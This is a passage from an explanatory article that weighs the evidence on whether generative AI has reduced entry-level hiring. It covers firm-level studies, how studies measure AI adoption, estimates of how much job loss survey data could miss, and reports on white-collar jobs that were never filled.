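Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum reached a different conclusion using US résumés and job adverts. They found that firms that adopt generative AI hire fewer junior workers, as the warning about replacement predicts. Because they looked inside firms, a general slump in exposed occupations can't easily explain the result. But they inferred adoption from adverts that ask for generative AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such adverts reveal who uses chatbots, since an employer can give everyone a subscription without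 recruiting a specialist. A firm that does recruit for these skills may be reorganising its work around AI, which would make it a better place to look for displacement, but it may also be changing in other ways that lead it to hire fewer juniors.

Employers mostly report little effect, or more hiring. Strada, a US education nonprofit, surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent had cut it, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5 per cent of firms say that AI has changed their staff numbers, and as many report gains as losses. These answers probably miss some effects of AI, because a manager who decides not to replace a junior analyst may not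 attribute that decision to AI.

### How the results can all be true

In the earlier example of two insurers, the one that adopted AI grew while its rival shrank by more. Suppose each used to hire five graduates a year, and now the adopter hires six and the rival hires one. Comparing the two firms would show that the adopter hires more juniors, even though graduate hiring across the occupation has fallen from ten to seven.

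There is little direct evidence that this has happened on a large scale. The firms in the Ramp study that never adopted AI were still growing slowly, at 1.6 per cent a year for the typical firm, and in Denmark adopters did not grow faster than other firms. AI could also reduce employment at firms that have not bought any. An insurer that expects to use AI agents in two years has good reason not to train a graduate now, but a comparison of firms by AI adoption would count it as a non-adopter.

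The measures of adoption also put firms and occupations in the wrong group, each in its own way:

| Study | What counts as using AI | Who ends up in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | An occupation whose tasks an LLM could help with | Occupations that could use AI but mostly don't, such as medical secretaries |
| Kharazian and colleagues | At least $100 a month on AI for three months, paid through Ramp | Firms whose staff use free or personal accounts |
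| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers say that their employer encourages chatbots | Workplaces where people use chatbots without encouragement |
| Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum | Job adverts that ask for generative AI skills | Firms that hand out chatbots and never advertise for such skills |

Mistakes like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose that chatbots cut junior jobs by 10 per cent in a workplace where everyone uses them, and by proportionately less elsewhere. In Denmark, 93 per cent of workers had used a chatbot in the workplaces that gave the most support, and 40 per cent in those that gave none. Junior jobs would fall by 9.3 per cent in the first group and 4 per cent in the second, so comparing the two would show a loss of about 5 per cent, half the true loss.

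Poorly chosen groups can't explain everything, though. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest changes, including a 5 per cent loss. If many Danish juniors had already lost their jobs to AI by 2024, the losses must have been about equal in workplaces that encouraged its use and those that didn't. It seems more likely that something else caused most of the job losses in those years, and that any effect of AI came later or in other places.

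### How large an effect could still be hidden

Studies that compare occupations more exposed to AI with the rest, across all ages, mostly find no sign that it has reduced employment. SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. This is reassuring only if the data would have shown job losses had there been any.

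Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large a loss of jobs could have gone unnoticed. Their worst case assumes that employers cut jobs to match all the time workers say they save. US workers spend between 4 and 6 per cent of their hours using generative AI and say it saves them between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of their hours, or about 22 minutes for every hour of use.

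Their model is simple:

$$\text{fall in employment} \approx q \times \text{share of work time spent using AI}$$

Here $q$ measures how strongly employment responds, and in the worst case it equals 0.36. Meng and Chen then repeated an employment comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using the government's monthly household survey, and found that the highest value of $q$ that fit the data was 0.39. In an occupation that does a tenth of its work with AI, employment would fall by about 3.6 per cent in the worst case. The survey can rule out only losses above 3.9 per cent, so it can't exclude that case. A second comparison gave a limit of 0.45, which excludes even less. Official statistics on occupations could settle the matter only if their margin of error shrank by at least half.

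The data don't show that the worst case happened, because they also fit no loss at all. The calculation assumes that every occupation responds to AI in the same way and that exposure scores track the hours people spend using it, which the survey by Bick and colleagues gives reason to doubt. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they chose some of their settings after seeing the results. These problems don't change the main point, which is that a loss of 2 per cent is hard to see in a household survey even though it would be more than 3 million jobs in a country with roughly 160 million workers.

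The calculation also helps explain how a tool that saves only 2 per cent of working time could have removed a fifth of young people's exposed jobs in the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations, so young workers in those occupations are at most 6 per cent of all workers. A 19 per cent shortfall among them is about 1 per cent of all jobs. Employers who saved 2 per cent of their staff's time could therefore have produced the whole gap by using half of the saving to hire fewer young people.

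That shows only that AI's effect could be large enough to be the cause. According to Meng and Chen, the recessions of 2001 and 2008 produced similar relative falls for young workers, and language models played no part in those.

### Jobs that nobody filled

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimates that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing because employers didn't hire. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the growth of white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and compared that with the actual number, about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

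"The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers write. "They're not being hired in the first place."

The estimated number of missing jobs depends on the trend used for comparison. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, used the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, information and business services grew by 1.9 per cent a year, and found a gap of about 3 million. Part of the difference between this and the 1.5 million estimate comes from counting different industries. The 1.5 million estimate would fall to zero if, for reasons unrelated to AI, white-collar employment would have grown by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year less after 2019 than assumed.

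The researchers mention higher interest rates and the hiring spree during the pandemic as other possible causes. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that the same industries have kept increasing their output while employing fewer people. AI could explain this, but so could companies hiring too many people in 2021 and then finding that they could manage without them.

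Job adverts link the gap to AI a little more closely. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. The drop is small, since a share that had averaged 20 per cent would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent.

People who are never hired because of AI are displaced just as much as people who lose their jobs, but they are much harder to identify. A graduate who would have joined the analyst's team gets no redundancy letter, doesn't appear in Gallup's survey of laid-off workers, and can't know that the job would have existed. Being skilled with AI would hardly have helped her, because the insurer had no job to offer. The unemployment rate of recent US graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before, but nobody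 can say how much of the rise comes from cases like hers.

The loss may also affect the analyst's own future. She learned what a normal week looks like for each repair shop by doing junior work. If nobody does that work now, the insurer will have few people with that knowledge when she retires, and they may be able to ask for considerably more money.

Employers can cut many jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who resign. US executives in a survey described by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected AI to reduce their staff by 1.2 per cent over three years. Payscale reported voluntary turnover of 8 per cent a year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 people would lose about 240 of them over three years, and it could make the expected reduction by leaving 12 of those jobs unfilled.
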